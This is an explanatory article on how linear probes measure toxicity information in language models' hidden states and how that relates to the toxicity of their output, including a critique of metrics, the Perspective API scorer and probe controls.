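# Correlations between what language models encode about toxicity and how toxic their output is, and why they do not establish causation

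## Background: toxic text, internal representations and probes

A language model is a program that continues a prompt with words that are likely to come next. Because developers train these models on huge quantities of web text, those words are sometimes insults, slurs or threats, which researchers call toxic. Researchers usually study toxicity by collecting what a model writes and scoring it, but they can also examine its internal representations. While a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for every word, and a small statistical model, called a probe, can often estimate from those numbers how toxic the text is. With both measurements for many models, researchers can compute a correlation between what the models encode about toxicity and how toxic their output is. It is harder to determine whether the encoding plays any part in producing the output.

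### How a language model turns a prompt into text

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and then a step called unembedding converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token according to them and adds it to the text. It repeats this process for each new token.

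Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described transformers in a way that much later work on model internals has adopted. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention reads information from one token's vector and writes it to another's, so the vector for the last word of a prompt can carry information about the first word. The MLP processes each token's vector separately.

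A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token after a given layer. It may contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A twelve-token prompt in a model with 32 layers produces 384 hidden states, which a probe can use as input.

How one hidden state relates to the next matters a good deal for what a probe can find. In a classical neural network each layer replaces the representation it receives. A transformer layer adds to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the rule as

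$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{F}_{\ell}$ is whatever that layer computes from the state before it. Applying the rule over and over gives the state after the last layer, $L$, as the embedding plus the contribution $\Delta h_{\ell}$ of every layer:

$$h_L = x_{embed} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta h_{\ell}$$

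This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs, but transformers with MLPs have the same additive structure. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes how the attention part and the MLP each add their output to the current hidden state, so any hidden state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the parts before it.

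As a made-up example, suppose a token's embedding is the two-number vector (1, 0). Layer 1 adds (0, 2), which gives (1, 2), and layer 2 adds (0.5, −2), which gives (1.5, 0). If the second number tracked whether the prompt is insulting, someone could find that information after layer 1 but not after layer 2, which cancelled it. The 1 from the embedding remains part of the final 1.5, though no layer did anything to keep it. Elhage and colleagues explain that information, once added, persists unless another layer actively deletes it. They also saw hints that some components delete information by reading it and writing its negative.

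So a swear word in a prompt enters the sum at the start, through its embedding, and its contribution may survive many layers whether or not any of them uses it. This is an inference from the architecture, not a measurement, but it is a reason for caution when someone finds toxicity "in" a layer.

If a trained language model represents toxicity in its residual stream, it probably does so as a direction that runs across many entries, and finding that direction takes statistical tools such as probes. Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. The space is also crowded. By their count, halfway up a 50-layer transformer the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In the hand-built transformers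 of *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), by contrast, one could more or less look up which number stands for toxicity, because each layer typically adds only to entries that still hold zero, so each entry gets its value exactly once.

### What counts as toxic

Perspective API, an automated service for scoring comments, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) adopted this definition and the service's scores, and most later work does the same. The definition is narrow because it covers only the effect on readers, and not whether the text is true or what its writer intended. A false comment can therefore score low if it is polite, and a friendly one can score high if it contains an obscenity.

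The toxicity score is a number from 0 to 1. Input toxicity is the score of the prompt, and output toxicity is the score of the model's reply. Because a model's replies to the same prompt vary, researchers often generate several and keep the most toxic one.

Toxicity takes several forms. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025), the central study on this subject, uses six scored attributes: General Toxicity, Profanity, Insult, Sexually Explicit, Identity Attack and Threat. These depend on wording to different degrees. Sexually explicit text can usually be recognised from single words, while recognising a threat such as "I know where you live", which contains no offensive word, depends on context.

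### What a probe is

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of a text from the hidden states of a larger model. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The method has changed little since then. Researchers run texts through a trained language model and record the hidden states. They then fit the probe on some of the texts, for which the property is already known, and test it on the others.

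The term "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied networks that classify images. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings without disturbing it. A probe has its own weights, and training them does not change the model.

The probes that matter here are linear. From a hidden state $h$ with entries $h_1, \dots, h_d$, a linear probe computes

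$$\hat{t} = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d + b$$

and the result $\hat{t}$ is its estimate of the toxicity score. Training consists of choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the estimates come close to the true scores. Waldis and colleagues then take the agreement between estimates and true scores on a given layer as their measure of how strongly that layer encodes toxicity, and call it information strength.

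A linear probe tests whether information is in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe is kept simple because a more complex one might do part of the necessary computation itself, and a good result would then reflect the probe as much as the model. Alain and Bengio illustrate why the form of information matters with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but people can quickly recognize the danger only from the picture.

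Even a linear probe can perform well when the model does not use the information the probe detects. Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers. The network had learned nothing about digits, but its layers happened to transform the images in a way that made them easier for a linear probe to classify.

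### Correlation and causation

The Pearson correlation, written $r$, summarises how closely pairs of numbers fall along a straight line. For each pair one notes how far the two numbers lie from their respective averages and multiplies the two distances. The sum of these products, rescaled, is $r$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

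The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. At 1 all the points lie on a rising line, at −1 they lie on a falling line, and near 0 a straight line does not help predict one number from the other. Gehman and colleagues report both a strong correlation and one close to zero. Three of them judged the toxicity of 100 web documents by hand, and their judgments correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83. When they cut about 100,000 web sentences in half and compared the scores of the two halves, the correlation was −0.08. With that many pairs, even this very weak correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

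Exchanging $x$ and $y$ leaves $r$ unchanged, so $r$ cannot distinguish cause from effect. Its value also depends on which measurements are paired. Across a group of people, faster typists may well make fewer errors, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. When one person is measured on different days, hurrying produces more errors. Both correlations can be correct despite their opposite signs, and neither establishes what would happen if a slow typist sped up. In the comparison across people, practice is a confounder, a third factor that influences both of the quantities being compared.

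One thing causes another if changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, changes the second. A good thermometer's reading tracks the temperature of a room almost perfectly but does not cause it. Warming the bulb with a thumb raises the reading but does not heat the room.

The claim that encoding toxicity causes a model's behaviour can mean two things. The first is that a given model uses the toxicity information in its hidden states to produce its output. A probe can show that this information is decodable after some layer. Whether the model uses it can be tested by altering only that information while the model is running. If the output changes, the model was causally using the information; otherwise, the information was only decodable. The second meaning, which concerns differences between models, is that a developer who made a model encode input toxicity more strongly would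 thereby make it less toxic. Showing that a model uses the information does not establish that strengthening the encoding would have this effect.

An intervention is a deliberate change either to a model's activations or to its weights and training. Holding everything else fixed is difficult because many pieces of information share the same space, so an edit aimed at one can easily disturb others.

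A probe alone cannot replace an intervention. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the method's two separate steps. Researchers first train the model on its own task, then train the probe on recorded hidden states, and the second step does not involve the model's task. The probe may therefore reveal a correlation between the hidden states and a property without showing whether the property is involved in the model's predictions.

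### How the question arose

Researchers first studied toxic output. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues gave five models about 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had them continue each one 25 times. Even harmless openings led to at least one toxic continuation about half the time. Ousidhoum, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Toxic Content in Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, examined the words that models filled in when given templates naming a social group. This is probing in a looser sense, since it works on predicted words. By 2024 researchers were fitting linear probes to hidden states. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained one on the last layer of GPT-2. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) trained one for each of four models, with test accuracies above 91%, and then used the probes to shift the models' activations, which made the output less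 toxic. In a preprint of March 2025, Waldis and colleagues systematically studied output and internal representations together. They measured how toxic the output of more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models was and how strongly the models encoded information about toxicity, then correlated the two. They claimed causal as well as correlational evidence for a link, and published the final version in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026. Since the preprint, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) has used probes as a training signal for a model with a billion parameters, and Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, have probed 16 models for harmful knowledge more generally.

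Waldis and colleagues found that models produce more toxic output on the attributes they encode more strongly, but that models which encode the toxicity of their input more strongly are less toxic.

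## Measuring how toxic a model's text is

Waldis and colleagues measure how toxic a model's output is by giving the model a prompt, sampling 25 continuations, scoring each one automatically and summarizing the scores in two numbers. Other studies make different choices at each step, so two studies can report quite different toxicity figures for the same model.

### From prompts to scores

The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of web sentences mentioned above. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so Gehman and colleagues oversampled them. They scored whole sentences, took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and then cut each sentence in two. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, became the prompt, and they kept the second half as a record of how the human writer continued. About 22,000 prompts scored at least 0.5, the usual cutoff for calling a prompt toxic,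 and about 77,000 scored less.

Waldis and colleagues use a subset of 22,000 prompts, some toxic and some not. To save computation, they shrank the dataset step by step as long as the scores on all six attributes showed no statistically significant difference from those on the full set.

They sample continuations at a temperature of 1.0 with nucleus sampling at 0.9. Temperature rescales the model's token scores before they become probabilities. A value of 1.0 leaves the scores unchanged, and lower values make the most likely tokens even more likely. Nucleus sampling then draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If a slur falls in the remaining 10%, the model cannot produce it at that point, however many continuations they sample.

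The Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw runs, then scores every continuation on each attribute.

### Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity correlation

For a prompt $p$, let $t_p$ be its own score and $t_{p,1}, \dots, t_{p,25}$ the scores of its continuations. The worst continuation has the score

$$m_p = \max_{1 \le j \le 25} t_{p,j}$$

Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the average of these maxima over all prompts $P$:

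$$\mathrm{EMT} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} m_p$$

Toxicity correlation (TC) is the Pearson correlation between $t_p$ and $m_p$ over the same prompts. EMT estimates how toxic the model's worst output tends to be, while TC measures how closely the toxicity of that output follows the toxicity of the prompt.

Here is an invented example with three prompts and four continuations each:

| Prompt | Prompt score | Continuation scores | Maximum |
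|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.40 |

EMT is (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.40, although the twelve continuations average 0.225. For TC, the prompt scores differ from their mean by −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the maxima differ from theirs by −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The products of the paired differences sum to 0.03, and dividing by $\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.02} = 0.06$ gives a TC of 0.5. Adding 0.2 to every continuation score would raise EMT to 0.60 and leave TC at 0.5.

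EMT also depends on the number of samples. Suppose a model writes a harmless continuation scoring 0.1 in 98 cases out of 100, and an abusive one scoring 0.9 in the other two. Its average score is about 0.12. Among five samples, the chance of at least one abusive continuation is $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.10$, so the expected maximum is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.18$. Among 25 samples, the chance is $1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 0.40$, and the expected maximum rises to 0.42 even though the model is unchanged. Gehman and colleagues saw this increase when GPT-2 wrote without a prompt. Its expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

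### Six attributes that are not six separate things

The documentation of the *perspective package*, a tool for the R programming language, defines the five attributes other than General Toxicity. An identity attack targets someone because of their identity, an insult is an inflammatory or negative comment about a person or group, profanity is swear words and other obscene language, and a threat describes an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence. Sexually explicit text contains sexual references. According to the documentation, the models for these attributes are experimental, and Jigsaw trained them on less data and tested them less thoroughly than the main toxicity model.

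Waldis and colleagues report average prompt scores of 0.19 for General Toxicity, 0.12 for Profanity, 0.10 for Insult, 0.08 for Sexually Explicit, 0.06 for Identity Attack and 0.04 for Threat. General Toxicity, Profanity and Insult correlate strongly with one another, so a prompt that scores high on one usually scores high on the other two. The other attributes correlate only weakly with the rest. The six attributes therefore provide fewer than six independent observations, perhaps closer to four.

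To separate toxicity that sits in single words from toxicity that depends on context, Waldis and colleagues score each word of a prompt alone. Word sensitivity for an attribute $a$ is the score of the most toxic word minus the score of the whole prompt:

$$\zeta^{[a]} = \max_{w \in p} t_w^{[a]} - t_p^{[a]}$$

If "damn" alone scored 0.8 for Profanity and the sentence containing it scored 0.5, $\zeta$ would be 0.3. If the highest-scoring word in "I know where you live" scored 0.02 for Threat and the sentence scored 0.30, $\zeta$ would be −0.28. On average, $\zeta$ is positive for General Toxicity, Profanity and Sexually Explicit, and close to zero or negative for Insult, Identity Attack and Threat, which Waldis and colleagues conclude depend more on context.

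That is plausible, but the averages are weaker evidence for it than they look. No word can score below 0, so $\zeta$ cannot fall below minus the prompt's own score. For Threat, this means the average over all prompts cannot fall below −0.04. Most prompts contain no threat, and for those both terms are near zero whether or not threats depend on context. An average over only the threatening prompts would be more informative.

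### What six pre-trained models wrote

Waldis and colleagues ran the procedure on six pre-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v0.3. The results differ little between these models, and the table gives their averages. Instruction-tuned models produce text that is much less toxic, and their results differ more.

| Attribute | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts | TC, toxic prompts | TC, non-toxic prompts |
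|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Toxicity | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Profanity | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Insult | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Sexually Explicit | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Identity Attack | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Threat | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Toxic prompts clearly lead to more toxic text. Within each group of prompts, the relation is weaker. A TC of 0.40 means the prompt's score accounts for about 16% of the variation in the maxima, and a TC of 0.27 means it accounts for about 7%. The correlation over all prompts is probably higher, because splitting them at 0.5 leaves each group with only half the range of input toxicity.

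Waldis and colleagues also conclude that models are more toxic when single words convey the toxicity. This fits the results fairly well on toxic prompts, where General Toxicity, Sexually Explicit and Profanity score highest. But on non-toxic prompts, Insult, which they count as context-dependent, has a higher EMT than Profanity or Sexually Explicit and the same TC as Profanity. Because there are only six attributes and three of them overlap, I would treat this as only a tendency in the toxic prompts.

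Their claim that models "replicate and amplify" toxicity more than human writers do is based on comparing the models' continuations with the second halves of the original sentences. The models' EMT is 0.27 higher than the average human score for toxic prompts and 0.03 lower for non-toxic prompts. But the model figure uses the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt, while the human figure uses the only one available. In the invented example above, a model that imitated its human source perfectly would still score 0.42, compared with 0.12 for the source.

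The correlations have a similar problem. Waldis and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.02 between prompt and human continuation, but we calculate an average of 0.07 from the six values they print. Those values are about −0.03 for each of the three overlapping attributes and between 0.17 and 0.19 for the other three. Either average is far below the models' TC. Some of this gap follows from how Gehman and colleagues built the dataset. They selected sentences by the score of the whole sentence, so if a sentence selected for being highly toxic has a harmless first half, the toxicity must be in the second half. When we subtract the published gaps from the models' EMT for General Toxicity, we get an average score for human continuations of 0.39 after non-toxic prompts and 0.32 after toxic ones. Human writers do not generally become more toxic after a harmless opening, but the selection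 makes it look as if they do, and this lowers the human correlation.

Models do nevertheless tend to follow their prompts. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a language model from Google, reports that the toxicity of continuations closely tracked that of the prompt, and that large models sometimes repeat phrases from it. The comparison cannot establish how much more strongly models do this than people.

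### Measures in other studies

EMT is still common, but studies compute it with different settings. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, takes the maximum over 10 continuations of up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 0.7, while Gehman and colleagues used 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens. Fewer samples and a lower temperature tend to reduce the maximum, and longer texts give the model more chances to write something toxic. The benchmark also reports average toxicity, the mean score over all continuations, which does not rise just because more continuations are sampled.

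Gehman and colleagues reported both EMT and toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Like EMT, toxicity probability rises with the number of continuations sampled per prompt. HELM, a widely used benchmark, samples five continuations per prompt and mainly reports the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic.

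In 2026, the same metric name can still refer to different quantities. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested seven models on prompts from another collection, DecodingTrust, and scored the output with Perspective. For the pre-trained Llama 3.1, they report an expected maximum toxicity (EMT) of 0.84 on toxic prompts and 0.35 on non-toxic ones. Waldis and colleagues report 0.67 and 0.38 for General Toxicity, averaged over their six models. The difference on toxic prompts may come largely from the prompts. Zhang and colleagues also report a toxicity probability of 98.75% for Llama 3.1 on toxic prompts, which they describe as an average toxicity score. It can hardly be an average score, because it would then exceed the expected maximum of 0.84. It would make sense as the share of prompts with a toxic continuation, which is how Gehman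 and colleagues define toxicity probability.

TC is used less often than EMT, but it has an advantage for studying how a model's encoding of toxicity affects its behaviour. A model can have a low EMT either because it ignores toxic prompts or because it rarely writes anything toxic. TC at least concerns the link between prompt and output.

### What the scorer puts into the numbers

Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, says that a score of 0.8 means 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Gehman and colleagues also read the scores as probabilities, because Jigsaw had calibrated them. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the service. They object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Real text is far from evenly split, so a score does not correspond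 to the prevalence or severity of toxicity, or to how many people would agree that a text is toxic.

Perspective's scores also match human judgments less closely on model-written text. The correlation was 0.83 on web documents but only 0.65 on 100 texts written by GPT-2. Such errors especially affect EMT because it uses only the highest score among 25 continuations, which will sometimes belong to a harmless text that Perspective overrates.

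**Changes between versions.** Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective for their paper *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19 for prompts and from 0.38 to 0.28 for human continuations.

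They also rescored the output of the 37 models then in HELM. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. Rescoring a detoxification method published only months earlier lowered its EMT from 33.2% to 23.6%.

A uniform change in scores would have little effect on TC, because a Pearson correlation stays the same when all scores shift by a constant or shrink in proportion. It could still change EMT and any measure that uses the 0.5 cutoff. The actual change differed between attributes. Pozzobon and colleagues measured how far each attribute's scores would have to move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one, and found distances of 0.189 for Threat, 0.097 for general toxicity and 0.093 for Profanity. A ranking of attributes by toxicity can therefore depend on when someone ran the scorer.

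This may affect the main study, by Waldis and colleagues. Their average prompt score, 0.19, matches the 2023 rescoring, but we calculate from their results that the human continuations average about 0.38, which matches the 2020 scores. They most likely combined scores from two versions. If their model outputs also have recent scores, the human text looks about 0.10 more toxic than it should in comparison. That error would shrink the reported gap between models and humans. However, comparing the worst of 25 model outputs with a single human continuation inflates the gap, and the published figures do not show which effect is larger.

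**Missed toxicity and false positives.** Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom or in reply to what. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only from background knowledge. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later studies found that it disproportionately flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs. It also gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97.

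Hartmann and colleagues think these patterns point to a reliance on surface features, such as identity terms and markers of dialect. If so, the scorer alone could produce part of the attribute-level results. It easily detects toxicity in a conspicuous word, whether in the prompt or the output, but may give a veiled threat a low score in both. Models would then appear more toxic, and more likely to copy their prompts, on the attributes with high word sensitivity, even if they wrote threats just as often. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may miss some forms of toxicity and be biased, but every quantity they correlate depends on its scores, including the targets for their probes.

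### The withdrawal of the Perspective API

Jigsaw will close the service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers who already have access can score text until then. Jigsaw accepted requests for access or larger quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. The documentation of garak, a tool for testing language models, still lists detectors that call the API.

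After that date nobody will be able to repeat these studies exactly. A new team could sample new continuations from the same models and prompts, but could not get Perspective scores for them. The team could recompute EMT and TC from saved scores, but that would check only the arithmetic, not the measurement. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores provide a fixed reference for those texts, but not for newly generated continuations.

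Other classifiers exist, and each would change what the study measures. Hartmann and colleagues describe several:

- Detoxify, the most used open alternative, learned from data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free but has the old weakness, since OpenAI can change the model behind an unchanged name.
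- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take the definition of harmful text as a written instruction, so their scores depend on who writes it.

Using an open classifier with a fixed version would at least stop the scores from changing without notice. If the correlations kept their sign and rough size under that classifier, they would also be more convincing than the present ones, because they would no longer depend on how one commercial service scores text. The team would have to rescore both the prompts and the continuations and train new probes on the new scores.

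## Measuring how strongly toxicity is encoded

To relate what models write to what they encode, Waldis and colleagues also need to measure how strongly the models encode toxicity. Their measure, information strength, depends on the texts and the scorer that labelled them as well as on the model.

### The probing procedure

A toxicity score belongs to a whole text, while a hidden state belongs to one token. Waldis and colleagues therefore average the hidden states of all the tokens in a text, separately for each layer. For a text of $n$ tokens, the probe for layer $\ell$ receives

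$$\bar{h}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{\ell,i}$$

Because the probe is linear, its estimate for this average equals the average of its estimates for the individual tokens. Suppose one swear word in a 12-token prompt should raise the prompt's estimate by 0.5. The average divides that word's contribution by 12, so the probe has to give it a value about 6 higher than it gives a neutral word. In a 24-token prompt, the same word would then raise the estimate by only 0.25, even if readers found the longer text just as offensive. Attention can help by copying information about the swear word into the states of later tokens, which may be one reason probes improve over the first few layers.

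Waldis and colleagues train each probe for 20 epochs, or passes over the training texts, and keep the version from the epoch that does best on a separate development set. The other settings are the same for every layer: a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 16 texts, and a dropout rate of 0.2, which blanks out a random fifth of the inputs at each training step. They split the data into four folds, so that different texts are used for training and testing, and repeat the training with five random seeds, which gives 20 probes for each layer, attribute and scenario. For a 32-layer model, six attributes and four scenarios, we calculate 15,360 probes, which is consistent with the total of more than 100,000 runs they report.

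Information strength is the Pearson correlation between the estimates $\hat{t}$ and the actual scores $t$ on held-out texts:

$$s_{\ell} = r(\hat{t}, t)$$

A strength of 0.83 means that the estimates account for about 69% of the variation in the scores. Correlation does not depend on scale, so estimates that were all half the actual scores would still give a strength of 1.

### Four scenarios

Waldis and colleagues can average over the tokens of either the prompt or the output, and the probe can predict the toxicity of either. The peaks in the table are the highest values at any layer, averaged over the six pre-trained models and the six attributes.

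| Scenario | Hidden states from | Score to predict | Question | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Prompt's score | How strongly does the model encode the toxicity of what it is given? | 0.83 |
| Forward | Output | Prompt's score | How much of that information is still there while the model writes? | 0.73 |
| Output | Output | Output's score | How strongly does the model encode the toxicity of its own text? | 0.72 |
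| Backward | Prompt | Highest score among the continuations | How well does the state of the prompt predict the worst output to come? | 0.67 |

Waldis and colleagues conclude that models encode more about the toxicity of their input than of their output, and that they pass the input information on to the tokens they generate. They support the second claim by noting that information strength in the Forward scenario takes six layers to exceed 0.60, as one would expect if attention gradually carried the information over from the prompt.

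A Forward score could also be high because a continuation usually stays on the subject of its prompt, which would let a probe predict the prompt's toxicity from the continuation's own words. The delay suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because those words are available from the first layer. One could measure the transfer directly by giving the model the continuation without its prompt and probing again, since any strength lost would have come from the prompt.

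The Backward scenario also needs a baseline. If a probe recovered only the prompt's own score, and did so perfectly, its correlation with the highest output score would equal the toxicity correlation (TC) from the previous section. TC averages at most 0.40 within the toxic and non-toxic prompt groups, but is probably higher over all prompts together. Some of the 0.67 correlation therefore reflects information about the input, which helps predict the output because models tend to follow their prompts.

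### Where in the network the information is

In all four scenarios, information strength rises to a peak in the first third of the layers, then declines gradually through the middle third and further in the last third. The 20 probes also agree less in later layers. Layers 1 and 23 have similar strength, but the standard deviation is 0.006 at layer 1 and 0.038 at layer 23.

This growing spread may come more from how the probes were trained than from the models. A linear probe trained to convergence on the same texts should reach nearly the same weights whatever the seed. Hidden states in transformers usually grow larger with depth, so a fixed learning rate may suit early layers better than later ones. If so, better-tuned probes would remove part of the decline. Differences between folds also contribute to the spread, so the published deviations cannot show whether probe training is the main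 cause.

Models encode General Toxicity and other attributes that depend heavily on specific words more strongly than attributes that depend on context, such as Threat. The encoding of Sexually Explicit is strongest in low layers, and that of Identity Attack is strongest around layer 7. Waldis and colleagues explain that lower layers probably capture surface features, whereas information about context takes more layers to build up.

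Earlier work had located toxicity much higher in the network. In layers 12 to 19 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* found weight vectors that promote toxic words. The paper projects each vector onto the vocabulary by multiplying it with the embedding of every token and listing the tokens with the highest products. If the list consists of swear words, adding that vector to the hidden state makes swear words more likely to come next.

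Both results can be correct because they measure different things. The projection finds weights that push the model towards writing toxic words, and these can sit in late layers, close to where the model produces its next token. Waldis and colleagues measure whether the hidden states contain information about how toxic a text is, which can be present in much earlier layers. Early layers may also hold that information along directions that do not align with the output vocabulary. A probe can learn such directions, but projecting them onto the vocabulary would show only an unremarkable list of words.

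The directions change from layer to layer. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) trained toxicity probes at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, also used in the main study, and compared their weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Neighbouring layers were moderately similar, but most pairs of layers had a similarity below 0.5, especially among the early ones. The GPT-2 search looked for weights that resembled a probe on the last layer, so it would tend to miss early vectors even if they encoded toxicity just as well.

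Newer studies find toxicity at different depths depending on the model and the method. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) compared average activations on toxic and neutral prompts, and how strongly each layer's gradients responded to them. They found toxicity mainly in the early layers of Qwen2.5 and TinyLlama, but in layers 19 to 23 of Llama-3.2-3B. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trained probes for harmful content on each layer and found that probes on middle layers performed better than those on the last layer. This agrees with the decline in late layers in the main study, but not with its peak in the first third of the layers.

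Even within a single model, a toxicity signal can originate in one layer and rise most steeply in another. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the score of a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B back to the components that produce it. Two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One responds to expletives and slurs, and the other to insults about someone's intelligence or sanity. Yet the probe's score rose most steeply at layer 22, near the end of the network.

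### Selectivity and description length

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to tell how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to learn the task. Hewitt and Liang train probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they give each word in the vocabulary a random but fixed part of speech, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

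A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer did hardly better on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of only 4.5. This supports the choice of linear probes in the main study, although the linear probe's 71.2% on the control task means that it also memorised a lot.

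Hewitt and Liang also found that selectivity can change the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there, not because the layer represents parts of speech better. The same could be true of toxicity. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes identified the input token very well in the earliest layers and less well in the middle ones. If the toxicity probes relied largely on recognising words, information strength would therefore be expected to peak early.

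Waldis and colleagues cite this method but run a different control. They shuffle the toxicity scores among the texts, retrain the probes, and find a large gap between the results with true and shuffled scores. They take this as evidence that the probes cannot learn random signals.

The gap is real, but it was almost certain to appear, because nothing about a text predicts its score once the scores are shuffled. A probe trained on some texts therefore learns nothing that applies to the others, and its held-out correlation should be near zero for any representation. Selectivity then nearly equals information strength. The control would catch a mistake in the evaluation, such as testing probes on their own training texts. Hewitt and Liang distinguish their control from labels randomised example by example, because theirs has a structure that a probe can learn.

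A closer equivalent for toxicity would give every word in the vocabulary a fixed random score and label each prompt with the average score of its words. If probes predicted these labels well, that would show they can do a good deal by recognising words alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to match a control to a suspected shortcut. The position of a hidden state in a chain of reasoning predicted much of the outcome, so one control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the true labels only among states at the same position. The probes did better than the second control, so they were using more than position.

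Control tasks have also been criticized. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another test suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation contains nothing about randomly assigned labels. If hidden states encode word identity, they already contain most of what the control task requires, so a high control score need not be due to the probe.

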